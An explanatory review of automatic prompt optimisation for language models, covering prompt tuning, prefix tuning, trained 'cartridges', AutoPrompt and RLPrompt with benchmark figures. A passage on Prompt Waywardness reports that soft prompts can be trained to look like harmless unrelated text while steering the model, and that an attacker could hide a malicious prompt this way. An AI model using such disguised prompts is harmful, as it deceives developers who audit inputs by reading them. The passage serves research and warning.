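# Automatic Prompt Optimisation for Large Language Models: Soft Prompts, Token Search and Textual Gradients

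## What prompt optimisation is and why it began as a cheaper alternative to fine-tuning

Automatic prompt optimisation is a family of methods that make a language model better at a task by changing its input and leaving the model itself unchanged. Doing this by hand, trying one instruction after another, is called prompt engineering. The automatic methods use a program for the trial and error, which scores each version of the input on examples with known answers and keeps the versions that score well. Researchers have published such methods since about 2020, when the obvious alternative was fine-tuning, which changes the model instead of its input and was expensive for large models.

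### Tokens, embeddings and weights

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. The model uses a table to replace each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 in T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters). Later layers multiply and add these lists using many more numbers, called weights or parameters, and produce a probability for each possible next token.

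A prompt is the text given to the model along with the input. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), an early survey, uses the example of a film review, "I love this movie." A template adds the words "Overall, it was a ___ movie", the model fills the blank, and a program counts "fantastic" as a positive label and "terrible" as a negative one. A prompt can also include an instruction or a few demonstrations (worked examples with their answers). The model's weights do not change, so researchers call the model frozen.

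Ordinary training changes the model's weights. It needs a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. For language models this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats with the next batch of examples. This works because weights are continuous, so a small change in a weight, such as from 0.731 to 0.730, changes the loss by a correspondingly small amount.

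### What fine-tuning cost

According to Liu and colleagues, language research settled on a two-stage method between 2017 and 2019. A laboratory trains a general model on a huge amount of raw text, and a developer then continues the training on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews already marked positive or negative. This second stage, called fine-tuning, gave excellent results, but it needed a lot of hardware, as well as labelled data that does not exist in bulk for many tasks.

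Memory was the immediate obstacle to fine-tuning. With Adam, a standard training algorithm, every byte of trainable weights requires another byte for its gradient and two more for running averages, and intermediate results take up further memory. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) puts the total at 12 to 20 times the size of the weights. When BERT Large came out in 2018 with 350 million parameters, a 12-gigabyte graphics processor didn't have enough memory to fine-tune it on even one 512-token text at a time. Over the next five years, public models grew about 500-fold, while the memory of a single processor grew less than tenfold.

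Full fine-tuning also requires a lot of storage, because it produces a complete new set of weights for each task. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and takes up 350 gigabytes, so a company with a hundred tasks would have to store 35 terabytes and load a different model for each kind of request.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way round most of this that still changes the weights. Their low-rank adapters leave the original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and add a correction to it:

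$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ very small. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the size Hu and colleagues cite for GPT-3, setting $r = 4$ means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. The stored file for one GPT-3 task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so the shared model and the files for a hundred tasks together took up 354 gigabytes. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

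A prompt takes up even less space. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) noted in *AutoPrompt*, one of the first automatic methods, that a prompt needs no disk space for model checkpoints and runs on an off-the-shelf model. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) made the same argument for trained vectors placed before the input, which need 20,480 numbers per task, compared with 11 billion for another copy of T5-XXL. The savings were mainly in storage and serving. The search could still be slow, and Shin and colleagues' settings search for one sentiment task took two days on eight graphics processors.

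Hand-written prompts performed worse than fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with a prompt and a few demonstrations, while a fine-tuned T5-XXL scored 89.3 with a sixteenth of the parameters. Lester and colleagues cited this 17.5-point gap to argue for optimising the prompt instead of writing it by hand.

LoRA removed much of the storage argument within a year of AutoPrompt, but it did not help developers who cannot access a model's weights. Many of the strongest models are available only through an API, a service that takes in text and returns text. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *GEPA* that many applications cannot fine-tune the best-performing models. Some companies have sold fine-tuning as a service on their own servers, but OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve version. The company says it notified developers of the changes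 on May 7, 2026. According to a copy of the notice that a user posted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can run training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

### Wording changes the score

Prompt optimisation matters because a model's answers can depend on which of several sensible wordings it is given. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares two instructions on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Google's PaLM 2-L answered 71.8% of the test questions correctly with "Let's think step by step." and 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." The test set has 1,319 questions, so the difference is nearly 300 answers, which is far beyond chance and which a person would not predict from the meaning of the two sentences.

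PaLM 2-L is an old model, and that version had no training in following instructions. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer open-weight models by rewording each question in about twenty ways while keeping the answer fixed. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on GSM8K in the original wording. Its score falls to 38.2% if a question counts only when the model gets every rewording right, and rises to 99.2% if one right answer is enough. Both extremes exaggerate what a single prompt could do, since the first requires a long run of successes and the second chooses the wording after seeing the answers. Even so, rewording could lower Phi-4's score by 55 points but raise it by less than 6, and the possible loss was bigger than the possible gain in all twelve cases where a model started above 60%. Headroom is the difference between the starting prompt's score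 and the best score that any prompt could reach with the same model, and a strong model on an easy benchmark has little of it.

Other measurements from the last year or so vary, and the possible gain from optimising a prompt seems to depend heavily on the task and the model. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 rated academic papers, and prompts with identical meaning gave correlations with the reference ratings from 0.176 to 0.279. In *KairosAgent* (2026), a system for forecasting time series, rewording part of the system prompt changed accuracy by +0.17, −1.95 and +1.71 points in three domains, which looks like noise. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 12,000 instructions in eleven versions each and found that when an instruction's average score was higher, its scores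 also varied less between versions. This is probably partly because scores near the top of a scale that stops at 100 have little room to spread.

### The problem stated formally

Let $x$ be an input from some task, $y$ the information needed to judge the answer, $p$ the prompt, and $m$ a metric that gives a score between 0 and 1. For arithmetic $m$ might be 1 for the right number and 0 otherwise, and for code it might be the share of tests that the program passes. The aim is to find

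$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\, m(\mathrm{LLM}(p,x),\, y)\,\big] \quad \text{using at most } B \text{ rollouts.}$$

$p^{*}$ is the prompt with the highest average score over all the questions the task might include. The model inside the brackets is the target model, whose performance the developer wants to improve. A rollout is one run of the target model on one example, including scoring, and $B$ is the maximum number of rollouts the developer can run. Agrawal and colleagues define the problem in roughly this form, but they also let the weights vary so that they can compare prompt optimisation with fine-tuning under the same budget.

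The formula leaves open what counts as a prompt, which accounts for much of the field's variety. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, divide prompts into discrete ones made of real tokens, continuous ones made of trainable vectors (usually called soft prompts), and mixtures of the two.

Searching over real tokens is hard. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token prompts, far too many to test. A gradient can indicate that the embedding at some position should move slightly in a certain direction, but the moved embedding will almost never belong to any token. Closeness in meaning also helps less than one would hope, as the two arithmetic instructions show. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, compares the task to searching over possible neural network designs, where each candidate also has to be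 built and tested.

Testing is where the money goes. Nobody can compute the average over all possible questions, so a program estimates it from $n$ examples, at a cost of $n$ model calls for each prompt. If the true accuracy is $s$, the estimate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$$

which for an accuracy of 80% and 100 examples is 4 percentage points. To tell an 80% prompt from an 82% prompt with any confidence takes something like 3,000 questions for each, or fewer if both prompts face the same questions and fail on many of the same ones. Yang and colleagues' default settings give an idea of the scale. They ran 200 steps with up to eight new instructions a step, and scored each instruction on 3.5% of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. That comes to as many as 418,000 calls, although a good instruction often turned up much earlier. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026)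 calls this evaluation the main cost of the whole business, a large fixed sum that the developer pays before the prompt does any useful work.

### Splitting the examples, and what the developer can see

A program that tries hundreds of prompts on the same few examples will find some that do well on those examples by luck. The standard precaution is to divide the data. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) splits 100, 200 or 300 examples in half. The program collects the questions that the current prompt gets wrong in the first half, the training set, and prompts a language model for revisions. It uses the other half, the validation set, to choose between the revised prompts. At the end, it measures only the chosen prompt on a separate test set.

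Researchers do not always keep test data out of prompt selection. Yang and colleagues had training and test sets but no validation set, and their main GSM8K table lists the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models. Choosing by test score slightly inflates the reported accuracy, even with 1,319 questions.

Methods also differ in the access they need to the target model. A developer who holds the weights can compute gradients back through the frozen model to the prompt's embeddings, which shows how each position in the prompt affects the loss. Prompt tuning and AutoPrompt both depend on this. A developer with only an API can only see the model's answers and score them. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) defines its objective for this case, without access to weights, internal activations or gradients.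 Such methods commonly use an optimiser model, a language model that writes or revises prompts for the target model and may be the target model itself.

### The competing views

Researchers disagree about how to optimise prompts and whether to do it at all. Lester and colleagues train vectors instead of choosing words, which makes gradient descent possible but produces a prompt that nobody can read. Shin and colleagues search real tokens, using the gradient to suggest which ones to try. Yang and colleagues have a language model propose prompts and select the best scorers, without using a gradient. In ProTeGi, and later in GEPA by Agrawal and colleagues, written criticism replaces the gradient. A language model examines the failures, describes what went wrong and revises the prompt. Others, such as Hu and colleagues, prefer to change the weights, now that adapters have reduced the computing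 resources this takes, and object that a trained prompt takes up room in the input. Still others think strong models have little to gain from any of these methods, and might cite the small improvement over Phi-4's original score.

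## Training vectors instead of words: prefix tuning and prompt tuning

A language model's layers work only on embeddings, so researchers who train soft prompts don't limit themselves to embeddings that stand for tokens. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes this as dropping the constraint that the embeddings in a prompt must belong to words of a natural language. Without that constraint, a prompt is a block of numbers that gradient descent can train just as it trains weights.

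*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) starts from the observation that the right context can steer a frozen model. For example, putting the word "Barack" before a blank makes a model much more likely to fill it with "Obama". Li and Liang looked for a context that would steer a model through a whole task, such as turning a table into a sentence. Plain instructions rarely did this at the time. In their early tests, GPT-2 and BART, two models from 2019, failed when told to summarise a table in one sentence, and only GPT-3 succeeded. Trained vectors in 2021 therefore partly made up for models' inability to follow instructions.

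### Prompt tuning step by step

The simplest version is Lester and colleagues' prompt tuning. Suppose the task is to label film reviews and the model is T5-XXL, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers each.

1. The model's table turns a review of $n$ tokens into a matrix $X_e$ with $n$ rows and 4,096 columns.
2. The training program puts a second matrix $P_e$, with $p$ rows and the same number of columns, in front of it. The model receives $[P_e; X_e]$, which has $p+n$ rows.
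3. The model computes the probability of the correct label $Y$, and the loss is $-\log \Pr(Y \mid [P_e; X_e])$.
4. Back-propagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works backwards from the loss through every layer to the input. The program uses the result to move $P_e$ a small step. It leaves the weights and the review's own embeddings alone, and goes on to the next batch.

Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 such steps with 32 examples in each. They set the learning rate, which controls the size of a step, to 0.3 for prompt tuning and 0.001 for the fine-tuning they compared it with.

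With $p = 5$ this gives the 20,480 trainable numbers mentioned earlier ($5 \times 4{,}096$), about one for every 537,000 in the model. At four bytes a number, the prompt for one task takes up 82 kilobytes, while a copy of the model takes up 42 gigabytes. Their default of 100 vectors comes to 409,600 numbers, about 27,000 times fewer than the model has. A server can also batch requests for different tasks together, because they all use the same weights and differ only in the rows at the front.

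Training the prompt takes less time than fine-tuning, but the saving is much smaller than those ratios because the gradient still has to pass through the whole model. When Li and Liang trained a similar kind of prompt on 22,000 examples, one pass over the data took 0.2 hours, compared with 0.3 hours for fine-tuning.

### Prefix tuning and P-tuning

Li and Liang's method, prefix tuning, puts trained vectors into every layer. For each position in the text, an attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In prompt tuning, the trained vectors enter only at the input, and the model's frozen weights compute keys and values from them. Prefix tuning trains the prefix's keys and values directly, with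 a separate set for each layer.

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers and uses keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, so a prefix of ten positions has $10 \times 24 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 = 491{,}520$ numbers, equal to 0.14% of the model's 345 million weights. Li and Liang found that training these numbers directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values. Instead, they trained a smaller matrix together with a network that expands it to full size, then kept only the finished prefix.

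On E2E, a dataset that pairs tables of restaurant data with written descriptions, GPT-2 Medium scored 69.7 BLEU with prefix tuning and 68.2 with fine-tuning. BLEU measures how much the word sequences in the output overlap with those in human-written references. Fine-tuning was better at summarising news articles, scoring 37.25 to 35.05 on a similar overlap measure, though a larger prefix, equal in size to 2% of the model's parameters, reduced the gap to 1.2 points. When Li and Liang cut the training data to between 50 and 500 examples, prefix tuning beat fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU points on average.

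They also tried training vectors only at the input, which is essentially prompt tuning. The E2E score dropped to 62.2 with ten vectors and 61.9 with twenty, and they concluded that input vectors were not expressive enough. Any prompt made of real tokens is also a set of input vectors, so they took these scores as an upper limit for methods that search over words, at least on this model.

*GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced P-tuning, which places the trained vectors inside a template, for example on either side of "Britain" when the model has to fill in the capital. A small network generates the vectors so that neighbouring ones depend on each other. On a fill-in-the-blank test of facts, an 11-billion-parameter model with frozen weights got 64.2% right with P-tuning and 23.1% with hand-written templates. Some of this gain may come from learning which answers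 are common, because the training examples and the test had similar distributions of answers. The SuperGLUE results are weaker evidence about the effect of trained vectors because, as Lester and colleagues pointed out, P-tuning also updated the model's weights in those experiments.

### The scaling result of 2021

Li and Liang's conclusion about input vectors turned out to depend on model size. Lester and colleagues trained prompts for T5 in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, on the eight SuperGLUE tasks. Fine-tuning was clearly better for the small models, but the gap shrank as the models grew. For the 11-billion-parameter model, T5-XXL, the prompts matched even a model fine-tuned on all eight tasks together. Five separately trained sets of prompts for T5-XXL averaged 90.5, and a majority vote among them reached 91.3.

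The prompts also easily beat hand-written ones. With a trained prompt, T5-Large passed GPT-3's score of 71.8 with less than a 220th of its parameters. The comparison favours the trained prompts, because they learned from whole labelled datasets while GPT-3 had only the few demonstrations that fit into its input. Lester and colleagues also measured the score on the same development set they used to decide when to stop training, which makes the prompts look slightly better than they were.

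They then varied the settings one at a time:

- **Length.** Most models needed more than one vector. Going beyond 20 brought little, and more than 100 seemed to hurt the larger models slightly. T5-XXL did well with a single vector.
- **Starting values.** Embeddings of the task's possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", worked best, and random numbers worked worst. At the XXL size the difference disappeared.
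- **Earlier training of the model.** T5 had learned to fill gaps in damaged text, so all its training outputs began with a special marker. Fine-tuning easily removes this habit but a prompt may not, and several mid-sized models never learned to produce a valid answer on many tasks. Lester and colleagues fixed this with 100,000 further steps of ordinary next-word training, a tenth of the original amount, which they needed to do only once for each model. T5-XXL again did well without the fix.

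Trained prompts often did better than fine-tuned models on material unlike their training data. Lester and colleagues trained both on questions about Wikipedia articles, where they scored about the same. On questions about school textbooks, the prompt scored 66.8 and the fine-tuned model 54.3. The fine-tuned model was ahead by 1.8 points on another Wikipedia dataset, which differed less from the training data. Li and Liang found a similar advantage on tables about topics absent from the training data, where GPT-2 Medium scored 45.6 with a prefix and 27.7 after fine-tuning. Small adapter layers inserted into the frozen model scored 48.3, so the advantage probably comes from leaving the original weights unchanged rather than from prefixes in particular.

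These scores are dated, since T5 and GPT-2 were released in 2019 and could not follow written instructions as today's models do. The finding that prompt tuning is weak on small models has held up, however. In *Efficient and Effective Prompt Tuning via Prompt Decomposition and Compressed Outer Product*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a SuperGLUE score of 68.27 for plain prompt tuning of T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters, and 78.41 for fine-tuning. Their own variant, which builds the prompt from a few shared components, scored 75.09. It also improved on plain prompt tuning by 5.59% at 11 billion parameters, so the 2021 method may not have been the best possible even at that size.

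### Vectors that nobody can read or move

Training a soft prompt requires gradients, which a text API doesn't provide. To use the method, customers who have only a text API need the provider to do the training or accept vectors from them in place of text.

A soft prompt also works with only one model. A prompt for T5-Small is made of vectors of 512 numbers, but T5-Base expects 768, so T5-Base cannot use it. Even when the sizes match, the same coordinates mean different things in separately trained models. A company that replaces its model has to retrain its soft prompts, whereas it can at least try a written prompt on the new one.

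The obvious way to interpret a trained vector is to look up the tokens closest to it. Lester and colleagues found that a vector's five nearest tokens were usually related, such as several forms of "technology". Prompts for a set of yes-or-no questions, a fifth of which were about nature and science, often had "science" and "engineering" among their nearest tokens. But the nearest tokens, read in order, did not form anything like an instruction.

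Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that such readings can be completely misleading. They added a term to the loss that penalises distance from a text of their choice:

$$\ell'(P) = \ell(P) + \gamma \, \mathrm{dist}(P, \text{chosen text})$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on the task and $\gamma$ was 0.01. The experiments used GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, with 62 chosen texts, half of them definitions of other tasks and half random sentences. For film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the prompts' nearest tokens overlapped 98% with the irrelevant text. A prompt with which the model classifies sentiment correctly could therefore read as an instruction to do something else. The average relative loss of accuracy was about 2% or less for every task, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

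Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for these prompts, so ordinary training won't necessarily produce text this deceptive. But their result means that developers can't verify what a soft prompt does by reading its nearest words and have to test it instead. They also warn that an attacker could hide a malicious prompt behind harmless words.

### What a prefix can and cannot change

Scores on benchmarks do not show whether trained vectors teach a model anything new. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix does to a single attention layer. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ without a prefix, and let $t_i$ be the layer's output at position $i$. Now add a prefix of one position with value $v_0$, and let $\alpha_i$ be the share of attention it receives. The layer computes its weights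 by dividing each exponentiated score by the sum of them all. The prefix adds one more term to that sum and leaves the other scores as they were, so

$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t'_i = \alpha_i v_0 + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i.$$

Suppose the word "it" gives 60% of its attention to "dog" and 20% to "park", and the prefix then takes half of the total. The weights become 30% and 10%, so "dog" still gets three times as much attention as "park". The prefix can only scale the old pattern down and push the output towards a fixed value $v_0$, which does not depend on the text. A longer prefix can push in more directions. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce queries and keys, and so change which words attend to which.

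Petrov and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers. They trained a single-layer model to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy, and then tried to teach it descending order. Fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while a one-position prefix reached 0%. They trained a second model on four tasks without indicating in the input which one to do, and a prefix for any of the four raised its accuracy to at least 90%. They then tested prefixes on two tasks that a 40-layer model had never seen. The model learned to sort digits and add one to each, which combines two skills it already had, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs, which needs a new skill, although a two-layer transformer can solve that task exactly.

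The equations above are exact only for one layer. In deeper models, the shifted output of one layer becomes the input of the next, so the attention pattern there can change to a limited extent. Other work also finds limits to what soft prompts can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning (2023)* proves that a soft prompt cannot make a frozen single-layer transformer memorise certain datasets, even ones with just two examples that share a token. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning (2025)* tests a model trained to predict flips of coins with random biases. Soft prompts improved its predictions when the coin was always one of two particular coins, but could not make them optimal. Fine-tuning the weights allowed more flexibility.

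Soft prompts are more powerful than real tokens. Meta's LLaMA-7B gives 24,426 different completions when prompted with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn. By changing a single trained vector, Petrov and colleagues found at least 46,812 different ten-token outputs, and they proved that a transformer can be built in which a single vector can produce any output. *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), by the same three researchers, argues that prompting can change a pretrained model's behaviour arbitrarily. This is possible for a transformer with suitable weights, but the digit-sorting model did not respond to its prefix in every possible way, and real models learn their weights from text, not from trained vectors. In practice, a prefix mostly selects and combines skills that the model already has. This may be why prompt tuning caught up with fine-tuning only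 on large models, which have more skills to select from.

### How LoRA overtook soft prompts

By 2025 LoRA, the low-rank correction to the weights, had become the standard way to adapt a model with little compute. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, call it the de facto technique and prefix tuning less popular. Anyone who can back-propagate through a model to train a prompt can usually train LoRA matrices as well, so there is little advantage in leaving the weights unchanged. LoRA can also change the attention pattern, and it takes up no room in the input, whereas a soft prompt lengthens every request. Lan and colleagues note that the best results typically need about 100 vectors. By shortening the prompt, among other changes, they made an 11-billion-parameter T5 run 31% faster than with ordinary prompt tuning.

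*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) tries to update prefix tuning by moving the prefix out of the attention calculation and into a separate module, so that a longer prefix does not reduce attention to the input. The paper's experiments did not include models with more than 70 billion parameters.

### Trained prefixes that stand in for long documents

Soft prompts have since gained a new use as compressed substitutes for long documents. While a model answers questions about a text, the server stores the keys and values for every token in a KV cache. For Llama 70B and a text of 128,000 tokens, this cache takes up 84 gigabytes. Li and Liang's prefix is also a block of keys and values, so a server can load a short trained prefix in place of the document's cache. Eyuboglu and colleagues call this trained prefix a cartridge.

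Their first attempt, training the prefix to predict the document's own text, gave a model that could recite the document almost perfectly but was bad at answering other questions about it. What worked was to have the model write questions and answers about chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens. The program then trains the prefix $Z$ to minimise

$$\sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(\cdot \mid \text{chunk}, x)\;\|\;F_Z(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

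where $x$ is the conversation so far, $F$ gives the model's next-token probabilities when it has the chunk in its input, and $F_Z$ gives them when it has only the prefix. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they agree. Nobody has to label anything, because the model's own behaviour with the document is the target.

Averaged over the benchmarks, a cartridge matched the full document's quality with 38.6 times less memory and let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. With an 8-billion-parameter model, each document first requires around 30 minutes of training on eight H100 processors, which is worthwhile only if many people ask about the same text.

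Prefixes also did better than LoRA here, by 4.5 points on a translation benchmark at a size of about 0.6 gigabytes. As the LoRA matrices grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With prefixes over a similar range of sizes, it fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%. The prefix's starting values still mattered, as they had in 2021. On questions about medical records, the model scored 29.9% when training began from random numbers and 55.3% when it began from the cache of the document's first tokens.

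How far a document can be compressed depends on its content. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained one cartridge per document on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. For stories, accuracy was 82.5% with the full text and 76.4% with a cartridge a hundredth as long. For company reports full of tables, accuracy was 66.8% with the full text, 62.7% with a cartridge half as long, and 23.0% with one a hundredth as long.

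They also disagree with Eyuboglu and colleagues about combining cartridges. Eyuboglu's team had joined pairs of separately trained cartridges, each covering one company's annual report, and the model answered questions that needed both. Hardalov and colleagues loaded cartridges for twenty patient records at once, and accuracy on five-way multiple-choice questions fell from 73.6% with only the relevant record loaded to 26.0% with all twenty. Training the cartridges together, with irrelevant ones present, raised it to 77.8%. Separately trained cartridges may therefore combine well in pairs, but apparently not in groups of twenty.

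A cartridge can also worsen a model's answers to questions unrelated to its document, because it is trained only on questions about the text and nothing in the loss preserves the model's other behaviour. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking small Qwen and Gemma models unrelated questions while a cartridge was loaded. The models did worse on general knowledge and instruction following than with the full document in the input, and they cited the irrelevant document more often. These tests are broader than the MMLU check by Eyuboglu and colleagues, which compared cartridges of different sizes.

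Laguna and colleagues found two remedies that take fairly little compute. One is to draw about 5% of the training data from general conversations and train the cartridge to reproduce the answers the model gives without it. Even 1% helped. The other is to compare each new question with the cartridge's training questions and load the cartridge only if they are similar enough. This check accepted more than 90% of the relevant questions and rejected more than 90% of the unrelated ones.

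## Searching for real words with the model's gradients: AutoPrompt and its successors

AutoPrompt (Shin et al., 2020), published shortly before prefix tuning, also uses gradients, but only to choose among real tokens. The finished prompt is a short text string that a developer can save and paste into the input of an unmodified model.

Shin and colleagues mainly wanted to measure what a model had learned from raw text. The usual test was to train a small classifier on the model's internal vectors. But a classifier has its own parameters and can learn the task itself, so a good score does not prove that the model already had the knowledge. A prompt adds no parameters, so if one gets correct answers from a frozen model, the model probably had the information. The best prompt found so far therefore gives a lower bound on how much the model has learned. Hand-written prompts gave a poor lower bound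 because a model could fail on a badly worded prompt even if it had the knowledge.

### One step of the search

Shin and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa, two models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in blanks. The template for film reviews is the review, a few extra tokens called trigger tokens, and a blank. With the best trigger tokens they found for RoBERTa, the review "a real joy." becomes "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___". The trigger tokens are the same for every review. They all start the search as copies of the model's blank symbol, so nobody has to guess a good wording.

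The model fills the blank with a word, so the program needs a list of words that count as positive and another of words that count as negative. To make these lists, it trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector $h$ that the model computes at the blank. The model scores a word by the dot product of $h$ and the word's output embedding, so the two vectors have the same length and the classifier can take the embedding in place of $h$. The program runs the classifier on every word's embedding and keeps the highest-scoring words for each label. For RoBERTa, the positive words included "marvelous" and the fragment "philanthrop", and the negative words included "worse" and "incompetence". A label's probability is the sum of its words' probabilities. Using three words per label instead of one raised accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa.

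The search then improves one trigger token at a time. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_w$ the embedding of a possible replacement $w$, and $g$ the gradient of the correct label's log-probability with respect to the embedding at that position. If the log-probability changed in a straight line, the swap would give

$$\log p_{\text{new}} \approx \log p_{\text{old}} + (e_w - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot g.$$

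The term $e_{\text{old}} \cdot g$ is the same for every replacement, so the program can rank all the words in the vocabulary by $e_w \cdot g$ alone. This is the first-order score. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that $g = (0.5, -0.2)$:

| Replacement | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.45 − 0.02 = 0.43 |
| B | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02 |
| C | (−0.7, 0.3) | −0.35 − 0.06 = −0.41 |

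The program shortlists the $k$ highest scorers, which are A and B if $k = 2$. It then tests each of them in the prompt on a fresh batch of examples and keeps the one that gives the correct labels the highest probability. These $k$ forward passes are necessary because a straight-line estimate is only reliable for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change, so B could turn out to be better than A.

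Shin and colleagues tried $k = 10$ and $k = 100$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $k = 100$, a step takes one forward and backward pass to compute the scores, then 100 forward passes to test the candidates. Testing every token would need 50,000 forward passes. After each step the program tests the prompt on held-out development data, and at the end it returns the prompt that scored best.

### What AutoPrompt achieved in 2020

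On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with positive and negative labels, the searched prompts were much better than a hand-written one but did not reach fine-tuning:

| Test accuracy on SST-2 (%) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 63.2 | 85.2 |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 93.5 | 96.7 |

The hand-written prompt was a single attempt, "this movie was ___", so a patient person might have done better.

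The second main test was LAMA, which asks for facts such as a person's place of birth. BERT's first guess was right 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt and 34.1% with the best earlier single prompts, which came from mining Wikipedia and paraphrasing. AutoPrompt helped most with relations that are awkward to express in a few words. For example, its prompt for the position an athlete plays was "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". Neither hand-written nor searched prompts did much better than chance on two other datasets, which test whether two questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another.

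Shin and colleagues also compared AutoPrompt with fine-tuning on 10, 100 and 1,000 training examples. A bug affected the results in the original conference paper. In the corrected version, fine-tuning does better on sentiment analysis, while AutoPrompt can do better on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The corrected paper's introduction still contains the broader claim that AutoPrompt is more accurate than fine-tuning when data is scarce, which the new results support only for inference.

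A later replication raises doubts about treating these scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, ran the fact test on 15 models. Hand-written prompts averaged 22.0% and AutoPrompt 32.6%, but a program that always gives the most common answer for each relation, with no language model, scored 26.9%. AutoPrompt fell below that baseline on all four sizes of GPT-2. Searched prompts might therefore raise scores partly by pushing a model towards common answers. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent the most obvious form of this by excluding proper nouns and training-set answers from the trigger tokens. They also acknowledged that on unbalanced data their prompts often just made the most common label more likely.

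Trained vectors averaged 43.4% in the same replication, and they take less time to find. In *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2021) report that an AutoPrompt search, which recomputed the loss on the entire training set at every iteration, took about a week on one V100 GPU, while P-tuning took 3 to 4 hours. They chose a prompt first and then fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise relations between words. The best of five hand-written templates led to a score of 70.6% on analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, compared with 62.3% for AutoPrompt.

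### RLPrompt: a search without gradients from the target model

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the gradient with reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called a policy, by trial and error to make choices that earn a high reward. In *RLPrompt*, the policy is a small frozen language model (distilGPT-2) with one small trainable module inside it. The policy writes a prompt token by token, the target model answers examples with that prompt, and the quality of the answers determines the reward. After training, the policy writes its most likely prompt, and the developer keeps only that text.

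The reward needs careful design. For an example whose correct label is $c$, Deng and colleagues first compute the gap between the probability of $c$ and that of the most likely wrong label:

$$\text{Gap} = P(c) - \max_{c' \neq c} P(c')$$

A positive gap means a correct answer, and the reward multiplies it by a larger constant than a negative gap. With the plain probability as the reward, the policy may find prompts that make the model give one label whatever the input. In the task of rewriting sentences in another style, some sentences were much easier than others, so the training method also compared each prompt's reward with the rewards of other prompts on the same sentence. Without that adjustment, training easily collapsed.

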